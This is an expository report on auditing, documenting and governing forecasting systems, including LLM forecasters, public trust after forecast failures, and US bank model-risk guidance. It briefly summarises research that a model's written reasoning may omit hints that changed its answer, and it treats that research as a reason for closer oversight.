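A model card is a short standard description of a model. For a flood model, the most useful line might be that nobody has tested it on floods above a certain size. For an LLM forecaster, the card should include the date when the model's training data end, because any test on earlier events may measure what the model memorized. Suppliers don't always publish that date, so Li and colleagues, who tested language models on Polymarket questions, had to estimate it for two of their four Claude models.

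The override log should also include cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. Suppose a fund's officers review 200 forecasts, override 20, and are right about 15 of those. A log of only the overrides would show a success rate of 75%. But if 60 of the 200 forecasts would have led to a wrong decision, the officers missed 45 of them, and the log would omit all 45.

An incident report needs a timeline, which investigators can take from the logs, and should separate confirmed causes from suspected ones. Each promised repair should have a named owner and a date so that readers can later check whether it happened. Near misses should also get a short report, because a gauge that jams harmlessly in the dry season could hide a flood in July.

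### Saving the forecast before the outcome

If staff choose which forecasts to keep after they know what happened, the records can make a system look better or worse than it is. Suppose a well-calibrated service issues 100 forecasts of a 30% chance of flooding, and floods follow 30 of them. Staff save all 30 of those forecasts but only 20 of the other 70, because the rest seemed unimportant. In the saved records, floods follow 60% of the forecasts, so the service appears to underestimate the risk by half.

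The software should send a time-stamped copy of every forecast to storage that the forecasting team can't edit. Any correction then becomes a new entry beside the old one.

Running the system again after the event is a poor substitute for records made at the time, especially for an LLM forecaster, because a newer model may have learned the outcome in training. Li and colleagues cite research in which telling a model to forget what it learned after a certain date did not reproduce real ignorance. In their own test, the Claude models scored no better on average on older questions, whose outcomes they could have memorised, than on newer ones. But heavily traded questions, which tend to concern prominent events, were relatively easy when the models could have memorised the answers and relatively hard when they could not. Memorisation may therefore distort reruns most for prominent events, which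 people are most likely to investigate.

### When the model changes or disappears

Many LLM forecasters use a model hosted by another company, and the model's name may not be enough to identify which version they used. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) gives the example of "gpt-4o", a name that the provider can move to newer versions, and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which always refers to one version. The log should record the version-specific name.

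Even a fixed model name may not identify exactly what produced a forecast. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers can change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), safety policies and supporting software without changing the address that customers use. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) points out that providers may also add instructions the customer can't see, so a log of the customer's prompt may contain only part of the input. These changes can be large. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on the same task, predicting a property of materials. One undocumented update changed a model's typical error within a day by nearly half an electronvolt, the unit of the prediction.

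Providers also withdraw models completely. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. About 42% were of models that the provider had retired by publication or would retire within the next two years. Only 3% were of models already retired at publication, so there was usually some time to repeat the work. But an inquiry into a failed forecast may start years later, when the model is no longer available.

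In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) describes a failure he can no longer investigate because the model was withdrawn. He asked eight language models to read a set of instructions and list the rules in it, and within ten weeks the hosting service had withdrawn four of them. A ninth model had returned no answer in 27 logged attempts. Sarkar suspects that his own program stopped waiting too soon, but he can't find out because that model is no longer available either. Others can still check his calculations using the 293 raw outputs he saved, though he began saving them partway through the work, too late for one of the models.

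An institution can avoid withdrawals by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends this because a user with enough computing power can keep running a known version. But the institution has to keep its own copy. Sarkar's models were also open, and he lost access because he was renting them. Keeping the weights also doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. For 72% of the combinations of model and instructions that Sarkar tested, repeated identical requests did not all produce the same list, so the institution still has to save each answer.

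For hosted models, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends recording the version, the access date, the prompts, the settings that control how the model chooses its words, and samples of the exchanges. Samples may be enough for research, but a flood service should save every exchange because it can't know in advance which one an investigator will need.

These records let an investigator check what the system did. To find out why, she may need to change one input and run the system again, which she can't do if the model no longer exists.

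### AuditForecast: a calculation with named steps

LLM forecasters usually collect evidence, discuss it in prose, and then give a probability without calculating it from the evidence. Even a perfect log of such a forecast would not show how much each piece of evidence mattered. Two systems published in 2026 are designed to fix this by having the model supply numbers or labels, which are then combined using ordinary arithmetic.

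Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, describe a system called AuditForecast. The language model first works out a base probability, with a standard formula if one fits the question. It then searches for factors that the base leaves out, merges any that share a cause, and gives each one a multiplier. A multiplier above 1 makes the event more likely. The multipliers apply to the odds, which for a probability p are p/(1 − p):

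final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. They stood at $296.71 overnight.

| Step | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base, from the price and its recent volatility | 0.308 | 24% |
| Weak stock index futures (× 0.85) | 0.262 | 21% |
| Repeated failure to stay above $300 (× 0.78) | 0.204 | 17% |
| Good earnings and a share buyback (× 1.12) | 0.229 | 19% |

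A forecast needs a record of how the evidence led to its probability. After 33 web searches, one of OpenAI's research agents gave a 75% chance that a company's shares would close above $300. They did not, and nothing in the agent's essay explained how it had reached that number. With AuditForecast, a reader can remove a factor they distrust and see how the forecast changes. In one case, removing the second factor raises the forecast to 23%.

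Cao and colleagues tested the system on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, all within a week of the forecast. They compared it with an ordinary search agent using the same language model, and with the market price at the time of the forecast. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Market and model | Search agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, GPT-5.4 | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
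| Polymarket, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.142 |
| Kalshi, GPT-5.4 | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| Kalshi, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.170 | 0.117 | 0.128 |

AuditForecast beat the search agent every time but did not always beat the market. Much of the improvement may come from the formulas. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and adding the factors improved this only to 0.094. When the model combined the factors in prose instead of by multiplication, the score worsened from 0.076 to 0.082, but that test had only 37 questions. The results are weak evidence about forecasts of floods or wars months away, for which there may be no standard formula.

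The trail did allow an inspection that would have been difficult with prose. For the stock questions, a language model compared each factor with what later happened. It rated 73% of the factors as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size, with far more overstated than understated. It also found that the system had missed about a quarter of the relevant factors it could have identified. For example, news of a ceasefire involving Iran drove a broad market rally in April, but only about half of the forecasts for one day included it as a factor, even though the system had often found the news. These percentages need some caution because the model had access to the outcomes, and a sound reason to expect a price rise can look wrong after the price falls.

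AuditForecast's report is also incomplete. It has fields for the evidence, the multipliers and the final probability, but none for the model version, what the user saw, or what anyone did next. The evidence is the model's own summary of web pages, so an institution would have to save the pages themselves. Cao and colleagues caution that the report "should not be interpreted as a guarantee of reliability" and that the underlying model, sources and judgements may still be biased.

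### LEAP: one piece of evidence at a time

In AuditForecast, the same model sees all the evidence and chooses all the multipliers, so it could settle on a probability first and then pick multipliers that produce it. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that makes this much harder.

LEAP starts after another program has collected the evidence. It calculates a starting estimate from past data if they exist. Otherwise, the language model produces one before it is given any evidence. The model then reads each item separately, without access to the others or the running total, and labels how the item bears on each possible answer. Fixed rules turn the labels into numbers. LEAP keeps only one item from each source, and a formula combines the numbers for the kept items with the starting estimate. LEAP measures an item's influence by recalculating the forecast without it.

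Chen and colleagues tested LEAP on 347 tasks with five language models, comparing its forecasts with those each model gave after reading all the same evidence at once. LEAP was more accurate with every model. Its Brier score was better with three models (with GPT-5.4-mini, it fell from 0.274 to 0.210) and slightly worse with the other two. In a subset of 60 tasks, the average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. Without the rule about shared sources, the gap was 16 points, because repeated copies of one report made the system too confident. Only 157 of the 347 tasks came from a forecasting benchmark. The other 190 were research puzzles about existing facts, most of which the team had turned into multiple-choice questions.

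An auditor could use the trail to check how LEAP forecast the highest price Apple's shares would reach on 23 January 2026. The model had misread an analyst's target price of $190 as an estimate of the daily high, and LEAP discarded it because it was too far from the starting estimate of $250.74. The final forecast was $250.16, and the actual high was $249.41. The ordinary method's forecast of $249.00 was slightly closer. Without LEAP's full list of numbers, a reader couldn't notice a possible fault that Chen and colleagues don't discuss. The previous day's high, which LEAP counted as separate evidence, was also $250.74, so the same price may have counted twice.

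Chen and colleagues accept that the trail doesn't remove risks from evidence collection or the language model. The search program may miss the right article, and the model may misread the articles it receives. They still want people to check the sources and experts to review important forecasts. LEAP processed about twice as much text as the ordinary method.

### Does a visible trail improve review?

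One experiment suggests that more information about how a system reached its answer helps a reviewer in some cases but not others, depending on the reviewer and the kind of information. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 paper by Zihan Chen, Lei Zheng and colleagues, tested five language models as reviewers of another system's work. It is unrelated to the satellite-image study mentioned earlier, which has the same main title.

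The reviewers judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one, in which case the evidence included a review that exposed the error. For each recommendation, the researchers kept the evidence the same and varied only the account of how the system had reached its answer. Every reviewer judged each recommendation with no account, with a short list of steps, and with longer lists that marked every requirement as checked. The most elaborate account of a bad recommendation falsely listed the failed requirement as verified.

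The reviewers caught at least 99% of errors at every level of detail, but longer accounts made some of them reject more good work. When the evidence didn't show which restaurant each review described, the reviewers rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with a detailed one. For one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the rate rose from 58% to 98%, while two Claude models changed much less. The Qwen model was also almost equally confident in its wrong rejections and its correct approvals, so its confidence could not have been used to identify the wrong rejections.

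Labelling each review with the restaurant's name removed a large part of the problem. With labels, the Qwen model rejected 25% of correct recommendations when it was given no account, but it still rejected 65% when it was given the most elaborate one. The equivalent for a forecasting system is to label every reading with its gauge and time.

The researchers calculate that a detailed account without labels is worth the extra suspicion only if missing an error does about 15 times as much harm as rejecting good work. Missing a flood might well do that much harm. But the calculation depends on a fall in missed errors from 1.4% to zero, which is small enough to be partly luck. The experiment also included no hidden errors or human reviewers.

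Reviewers may also trust a forecast too much. The physicians in the previous section resisted far fewer wrong answers when a cited source seemed to support those answers. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who trusted a model's verdict more also found fewer of the errors in its reasoning, though this is only a correlation. An institution should therefore test its report format on its own reviewers. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) suggests measuring whether reviewers can follow how the steps connect, find the step where an error began, and adjust their trust to the evidence. If reviewers do worse at these tasks with the full record, the service can show them a short summary and save the rest for investigators.

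### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may not accurately record how the model decided. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews the evidence. In several experiments, researchers put a hint in the question, and the models often changed their answers to follow it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Other work found that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on its answer. The reasoning tends to be more reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem, as with a calculation too long to do in one step.

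*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three conditions for a model's reasoning to count as a faithful record. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, include everything in the question that affected the answer, and be what the model actually used to reach it. Reasoning can meet the first condition and fail the last if the model chose its answer directly from the question and wrote a convincing argument afterwards.

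A flood service can test whether an explanation leaves out something important by changing evidence the explanation doesn't mention. If the explanation lists only rainfall and river levels, deleting a newspaper's opinion column from the evidence shouldn't change the forecast. If the forecast drops from 60% to 40%, the explanation is incomplete. The service should run both versions several times, because the model's answers may vary even when the evidence stays the same.

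AuditForecast and LEAP avoid part of this problem because a reader can repeat their arithmetic. But a language model still chooses the multipliers or labels, and its stated reason for a multiplier of 0.85 may not be the real one. The service should therefore save the model's written reasoning but not assume that it explains the forecast.

### How much paperwork is worthwhile?

Keeping records takes time. If staff at the bank in the earlier example wrote for five minutes about each of its 200 daily loan applications, they would spend nearly 17 hours a day writing, compared with 10 hours reviewing the 20 applications that the system escalates. Much of the writing would probably be worthless. People who must give a reason for every decision soon learn to use stock phrases such as "professional judgement", and none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed recorded reasons effectively.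 Extensive records can also give false comfort, because an agency may cite them as proof of care even if nobody has read them, much as the agencies Green described cited their human reviewers.

Software should log every forecast automatically, including the trivial ones, because nobody knows in advance which forecast will matter and each extra entry costs almost nothing. Effort can follow the stakes for documents that people write, so staff can save their writing for overrides, large payments and serious failures. At the bank, spending five minutes on each of the 20 escalated applications would take less than two hours a day. Regulators may require more documentation than this.

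An institution can test its records with a drill. Every few months, someone outside the forecasting team picks five old forecasts and tries to reconstruct what happened. If she can't tell which model version produced one of them, the log needs another field. If nobody has used a form in several drills or in any real investigation, the institution can consider dropping it.

The institution also has to decide how long to keep each record. Saved web pages take up space, and payment lists contain personal details, so it may want to delete both after a few years. The probabilities and outcomes take up almost no room, and it should keep them for decades, because errors in forecasts of rare events can take that long to detect.

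## What happens to trust after a forecast fails?

Most people who rely on a forecast never see its track record, so they judge it by the failures they remember, such as a flood that came without warning or an alarm that sounded for nothing. Some then abandon a system that is still better than the alternative, while others keep trusting one that nobody has repaired.

### Watching a model make mistakes

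*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react when they see a statistical model err. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They used data such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

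The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers, one watched the model make 15, one did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentile points of the truth.

The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model forecast were much less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 in the control group. People's confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed after they saw those forecasts fail, although their errors were larger than the model's.

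The low earnings help explain the reaction. A model that earns $1.78 out of $10 is within five points on fewer than one in five forecasts, so someone who watched 15 forecasts probably saw about 12 miss by more than that. It was reasonable to lose confidence in the model, but a mistake to bet on something worse.

Across the five experiments, 83% of people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model make smaller errors than the human, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. The result also held in an easier task, ranking American states by airline passengers, where people's errors were about twice the model's. Among those who saw the model outperform the human at that task, the effect was clear in a study of 1,036 people but was not statistically significant in another of 410.

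In the last experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, rather than their own. Seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it, though they seemed more willing to bet on it overall. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose own forecasts the algorithm could replace.

### A small power to adjust

The participants had to choose either the model or the human for every paid forecast. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) gave some people a third option: using the model but changing its forecasts. In three experiments, people were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and doing so made their results more accurate. This was true even when the changes they could make were severely limited.

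Small adjustments reduce accuracy only slightly on average. Moving a calibrated probability by two percentage points raises the expected Brier score by 0.0004. But even a change that small can push a forecast across a payment threshold, so a relief fund might allow adjustments to the published forecast and use the original to trigger payments.

The models in these experiments forecast better than the people did. Letting staff adjust forecasts slightly might make them just as willing to use a bad model, so an institution shouldn't treat increased use as evidence that a model is accurate.

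Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from algorithms to advice from people. In their experiments, participants moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

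The two sets of findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Neither Logg's participants nor Dietvorst's control group had just seen the algorithm fail, and the control group also had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.0 against 2.7). People may start out favouring an algorithm and turn against it when they see its errors. If they don't see the errors, the greater danger may be automation bias.

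### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a study of 4,162 survey responses from the south-eastern United States. A warning counts as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period. If people learn from false alarms to ignore warnings, a service that warns more often could protect fewer people.

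In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas that differed in the share of warnings that were false alarms, controlling for other influences on casualties. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. They estimate that a fall in the national share over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

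Warning services aim above all to reduce casualties, but casualty counts are indirect evidence of why people were hurt. The study didn't observe whether anyone heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms could also differ from other areas in ways that a regression doesn't fully account for.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of each event what they had done after real warnings. The false-alarm rate in a person's county predicted whether they took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Definitions of a false alarm varied widely, and nobody officially tells the public when one has occurred. Repeated false alarms might change habits without people keeping count, but some other difference between the counties could also explain the result.

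*Cry Wolf Effect?* found no such link between a county's actual false-alarm rate and protective action. Trainor and colleagues also list studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no harmful effect from false alarms. The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Some asked what people had done in a real emergency, some asked what they would do in an imagined one, and Simmons and Sutter counted casualties. The hazards also differ. Someone who leaves home for a hurricane that turns away can see on the news how close it came, but someone who shelters after a tornado warning may see only rain.

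The cause of a false alarm may also affect trust. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small town in Washington State, where an evacuation alarm went off repeatedly when there was no emergency. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and eventually found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. This is one town's experience, but it is a harder test of trust than a mistaken tornado warning during a violent storm, because residents could see no danger that made the alarm seem reasonable.

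### Raising the threshold or giving the probability

A warning service worried about false alarms could warn less often. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with a game in which students decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer aid advised students when to salt, using a threshold probability that varied by group. Some students also saw the probability of freezing.

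The final two columns below give the average expected cost per night of what people actually decided.

| Aid advises salt at | False alarms, as a share of advice to salt | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Advice only | Advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

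Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% improved decisions by only $17 a night, which could be due to chance. Showing the probability at the 20% threshold improved them by $59 and made people more likely to follow the advice.

The higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate by only four percentage points but tripled the number of missed freezes. Anyone who followed the advice every night would have spent $55,000 with a 20% threshold, $60,000 with 30% and $70,000 with 40%.

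*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, another experiment with a game of costs and losses, also found that people took protective action more successfully when given probabilities than when given only recommendations. Because the recommendations sounded certain, each false alarm did more damage. Combining a recommendation with a probability kept most of the benefits of both.

These games are a cleaner test than the tornado studies because the researchers controlled the false-alarm rate and saw every decision. But the players risked only a small prize, had time to think, and learned the outcome after each night. A family may hear one tornado warning a year and have minutes to respond.

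For a real warning service, the case for a higher threshold depends on how many more people would act on its warnings. If a service warns of 90% of tornadoes and half the people warned take shelter, 45% of those in danger are protected. If a higher threshold means that it warns of only 70%, more than 64% of the people warned must take shelter before more people are protected overall. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the US National Weather Service could not reduce casualties just by accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse. Better forecasts could reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes, but stating the probability in each warning is an easier change to try first.

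### Distrust before any failure

People can also distrust a forecasting method they have never seen fail. In 2026 the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, published a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults. It asked how accurate they thought different types of forecast were, and how confident they were in using each type for everyday and high-stakes decisions.

The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that about 80% of respondents would be confident using forecasts from physics-based models, compared with about 40% for possible AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, and 45% expected AI forecasts to be. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather* reports that 11% were "very confident" in machine-learned forecasts and 30% in established ones. Its totals for confidence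 are higher than the Met Office's, at 49.4% for machine-learned forecasts and 87.7% for established ones, and it doesn't explain the difference.

Much of the gap in confidence comes from uncertainty. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about a fifth of respondents didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, while fewer than 1% said this of physics-based ones. Among those who gave an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate. The Met Office did not yet use forecasts made solely by AI models in its operational output, so most people had no basis for judging them. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls the respondents' attitude "rational scepticism".

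Pope had earlier worked on a simple model of how a forecast's perceived value changes with a user's belief in its accuracy, described in *Quantifying how user-interaction can modify the perception of the value of climate information*. Similar reasoning shows why an early failure can reduce trust more in a new system than in an established one. Suppose someone expects a new system to be right half the time, and holds that belief as firmly as ten days' experience would justify. One miss lowers the estimate from 50% to about 45%. If the same person's 80% confidence in the old system rests on a thousand days' experience, one miss leaves it almost unchanged. It can therefore be sensible to lose confidence faster in the newer system, even when both make the same mistake.

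This gives a weather service a good reason to let people compare a new system's forecasts with the actual weather before they have to rely on it in a dangerous storm. It doesn't excuse the people in Dietvorst's experiments who watched a model beat them and then bet on their own forecasts.

### The Bank of England's inflation forecasts

In November 2021 the Bank of England expected UK inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring. Inflation reached 9% in April 2022 and 11.1% that October, against a target of 2%. In the Bank's own August 2023 survey, people dissatisfied with how it was doing its job outnumbered satisfied people by 21 percentage points, a record at the time. Respondents also faced high prices and rising mortgage rates, so their answers reflected much more than their opinion of the Bank's forecasts.

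The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and outside forecasters had made similar errors. Bernanke thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable in years that included a pandemic and a surge in energy prices.

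The size of the errors was therefore weak evidence that the Bank's system was worse than others. Inspecting the system gave stronger evidence of problems. Some important software was out of date, the main economic model (COMPASS) had significant shortcomings, and the Bank had put too few resources into maintaining its models. Years of makeshift fixes had made the system so unwieldy that it limited the analysis staff could do. Fixing these problems might not have prevented the errors of 2021 and 2022, but it could help staff find out sooner why a forecast is going wrong.

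Bernanke's 12 recommendations included urgently modernising the Bank's software, giving staff much more time to maintain models, and replacing or thoroughly overhauling COMPASS. He also wanted staff to highlight large forecast errors and explain their causes. He recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios and drop its fan charts, which showed a range of possible outcomes around its central forecast. He thought the charts had weak foundations and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly.

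That last recommendation is compatible with the road-salting results because the decisions differ. Being told there was "a 20% chance of ice" helped people decide whether to salt, but a household choosing a mortgage may get little from a shaded band around an inflation forecast. A scenario showing what would happen to interest rates if energy prices rose again could be more useful.

The Bank promised to act on all 12 recommendations. In November 2024 its report set out three cases for how persistent inflation might be. From November 2025, the published minutes included a statement from each member of the rate-setting committee explaining their vote. The work on software and models is harder for outsiders to judge than these published changes.

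Nor could they expect to see its effect in the Bank's accuracy by 2026. Say that the typical error, measured as a standard deviation, fell from 2 percentage points to 1.5. With the same limits on false alarms and missed changes as in the earlier formula for drift, the number of forecasts needed to detect this improvement is roughly

n ≈ 2 × [2.8 / ln(2² / 1.5²)]²

or about 47. At one a quarter, that is nearly 12 years. Even this assumes that the errors are independent and that the economy stays equally hard to predict. A few calm years would make the new models look good whether they were better or not.

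### Do explanation and repair restore trust?

A follow-up experiment in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found little evidence that explaining how a recommendation was reached could replace the probability. In an earlier version of LeClerc and Joslyn's game, explaining the mathematics behind the advice or its long-run benefits neither raised trust nor improved decisions.

Better forecasts may not restore trust quickly either. In another version of that game, people who began with a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. An ideal learner would have regained it. The person in the earlier example, at 45% after one miss, would be back up to 78% if 27 of the next 30 forecasts were right. But the game lasted only one session, and nobody told the players that a fault had been fixed, so it can't show how people would respond to a repair they had heard about and then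 seen work for a year.

Disclosing why a forecast failed is worthwhile even if it doesn't increase trust. Bernanke's review gave readers new and good reasons to doubt the Bank of England's forecasts. When USGS published what caused ShakeAlert's false earthquake alert, readers learned what needed to be fixed.

A repair deserves trust if the system now handles the case it got wrong and does no worse on others. USGS could run the faulty signals of 4 December and signals from real earthquakes through its new software, then publish how many false alerts and late warnings resulted. An apology or a clearer chart may raise confidence sooner, but neither shows that the repair worked.

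Public confidence and an institution's decision to keep using a system also depend on different evidence. The Bank needs some view of future inflation to set interest rates, because a rate change takes many months to have its full effect. After a forecast misses, the Bank has to ask whether another method would have done better. Neither its low standing in the 2023 survey nor a recovery in that standing would show whether one would have.

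Weather services have to decide how to respond to public doubt when they introduce AI models. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports that more than 200 experts met in October 2025 to improve how forecasters evaluate these models before putting them into operation. The Met Office uses shadow running to test upgrades before they go live. If such a test found that an AI model gave better storm warnings, public doubt would be a reason to introduce it carefully and show people its results, but not a reason to think the warnings were worse.

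The service can't ignore that doubt, because a warning helps only people who act on it. After an extreme heat warning in June 2026, the Met Office found that 96% of people in the area knew about it and 97% of those said they had taken action. High compliance is valuable, but it can hide failures, because people will keep following a system that has failed silently. The institution therefore has to be willing to withdraw a system that nobody has complained about.

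## How do institutions judge whether a forecasting system can be governed?

A forecasting system is governable if the people who rely on it can monitor, correct, stop and replace it, and answer for its results. Even an accurate system may fail on all of these. For example, a relief fund could rent a well-calibrated system from a supplier that changes the model without notice and keeps no old versions. The fund might not discover how little control it had until a forecast went badly wrong.

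Banks have the most developed practice here. Their lending, capital and fraud decisions depend on models, and government examiners check how they manage them.

### What American bank supervisors look for

On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators issued the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

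Both texts are about model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The 2011 definition included damage to a bank's reputation as well as financial loss, but the 2026 definition covers only "adverse financial consequences". A model that wrongly refuses thousands of good borrowers but loses the bank little money therefore carries less model risk under the new definition, though lending law still applies.

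A bank should decide how closely to watch a model mainly by the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the output, such as the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. A simple formula used for $40 billion of mortgages deserves more attention than a neural network that predicts queues at branches. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it and notice if its use grows.

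The regulators also want banks to assess risk across all their models together. Suppose a bank has separate models for loan losses, property values and deposits, and all three use the same unemployment forecast. If that forecast is too low, the models might be wrong by $60 million, $50 million and $40 million. Each error is within the $75 million that the bank tolerates for one model, but the total is $150 million. Reviewers who assess each model separately could approve all three and miss the combined error.

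#### Who is allowed to object

Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes to a model. According to the 2011 text, banks shouldn't leave this to the staff who use the model, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them and may think a model is safe because its results look good for the bank.

Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its model showed more interest-rate risk than the bank's own limits allowed, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The bank responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. The bank needed someone with the power to refuse that change.

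#### Testing a model before and after use

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and restrict its use or watch it more closely.

Federal Reserve guidance divides the review of a model into three parts. Reviewers first judge whether the model's design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. If the model is hard to interpret, they may learn more by comparing it with other models. Outcomes analysis then compares forecasts with what happened, and can also test the expert judgement built into the model. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

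Outcomes can take years to arrive. The 2011 text therefore called for banks to use early-warning measures soon after a model's introduction, as well as the longer test. For example, a lender could count missed first payments while it waits to see who defaults.

#### Models from a vendor

Even if a vendor refuses to show its code or training data, the bank still has to understand the model's design and check that it works for the bank's own customers. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank should demand the vendor's test results and known limitations, then test how changing the inputs affects the output. It should also keep enough knowledge in-house to cope if the contract ends or the vendor goes out of business.

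The older text called for a contingency plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable. The 2026 text has no equivalent, which is surprising because providers now withdraw language models so often.

### Fifteen years of paperwork

The two texts differ most in what they ask banks to write down.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of documentation | Without it, managing model risk "will be ineffective" | It "helps to support" good management |
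| Level of detail | Enough for a newcomer to understand how the model works, its limits and its main assumptions | No general standard, though validation includes documenting the main design choices |
| List of models | Purpose, restrictions, inputs, outputs, people responsible, validation dates, and how long the model should stay valid | Enough information to understand the risks |
| Business staff | Record why they chose the model | Nothing specific |
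| Vendor models | Obtain enough documentation to validate them | Document and justify any customisation |

A shorter list has some advantages, since even in 2011 the regulators expected that developers might not see the value of documentation, and advised banks to give them incentives to write it. But the new text drops some of the easiest and most useful entries, including who is responsible for a model and when its approval expires. A bank can still record both, which takes a minute. Without an expiry date, a temporary model can stay in use for years.

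### What SR 26-2 leaves out

SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank simply for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the letter that accompanied the 2011 text, applied to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to the bank's size and use of models.

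A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, including language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions for a user. The guidance therefore covers a regression-based credit score but not a bank's LLM forecaster. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. If a bank freezes lending whenever a model forecasts a default rate above 8%, the guidance covers the model but may not cover the rule, even though a badly chosen threshold could do as much damage as a bad forecast.

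Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked in May whether the Fed's guidance on AI was "fit for the future", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators left generative AI out of their guidance because the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern it.

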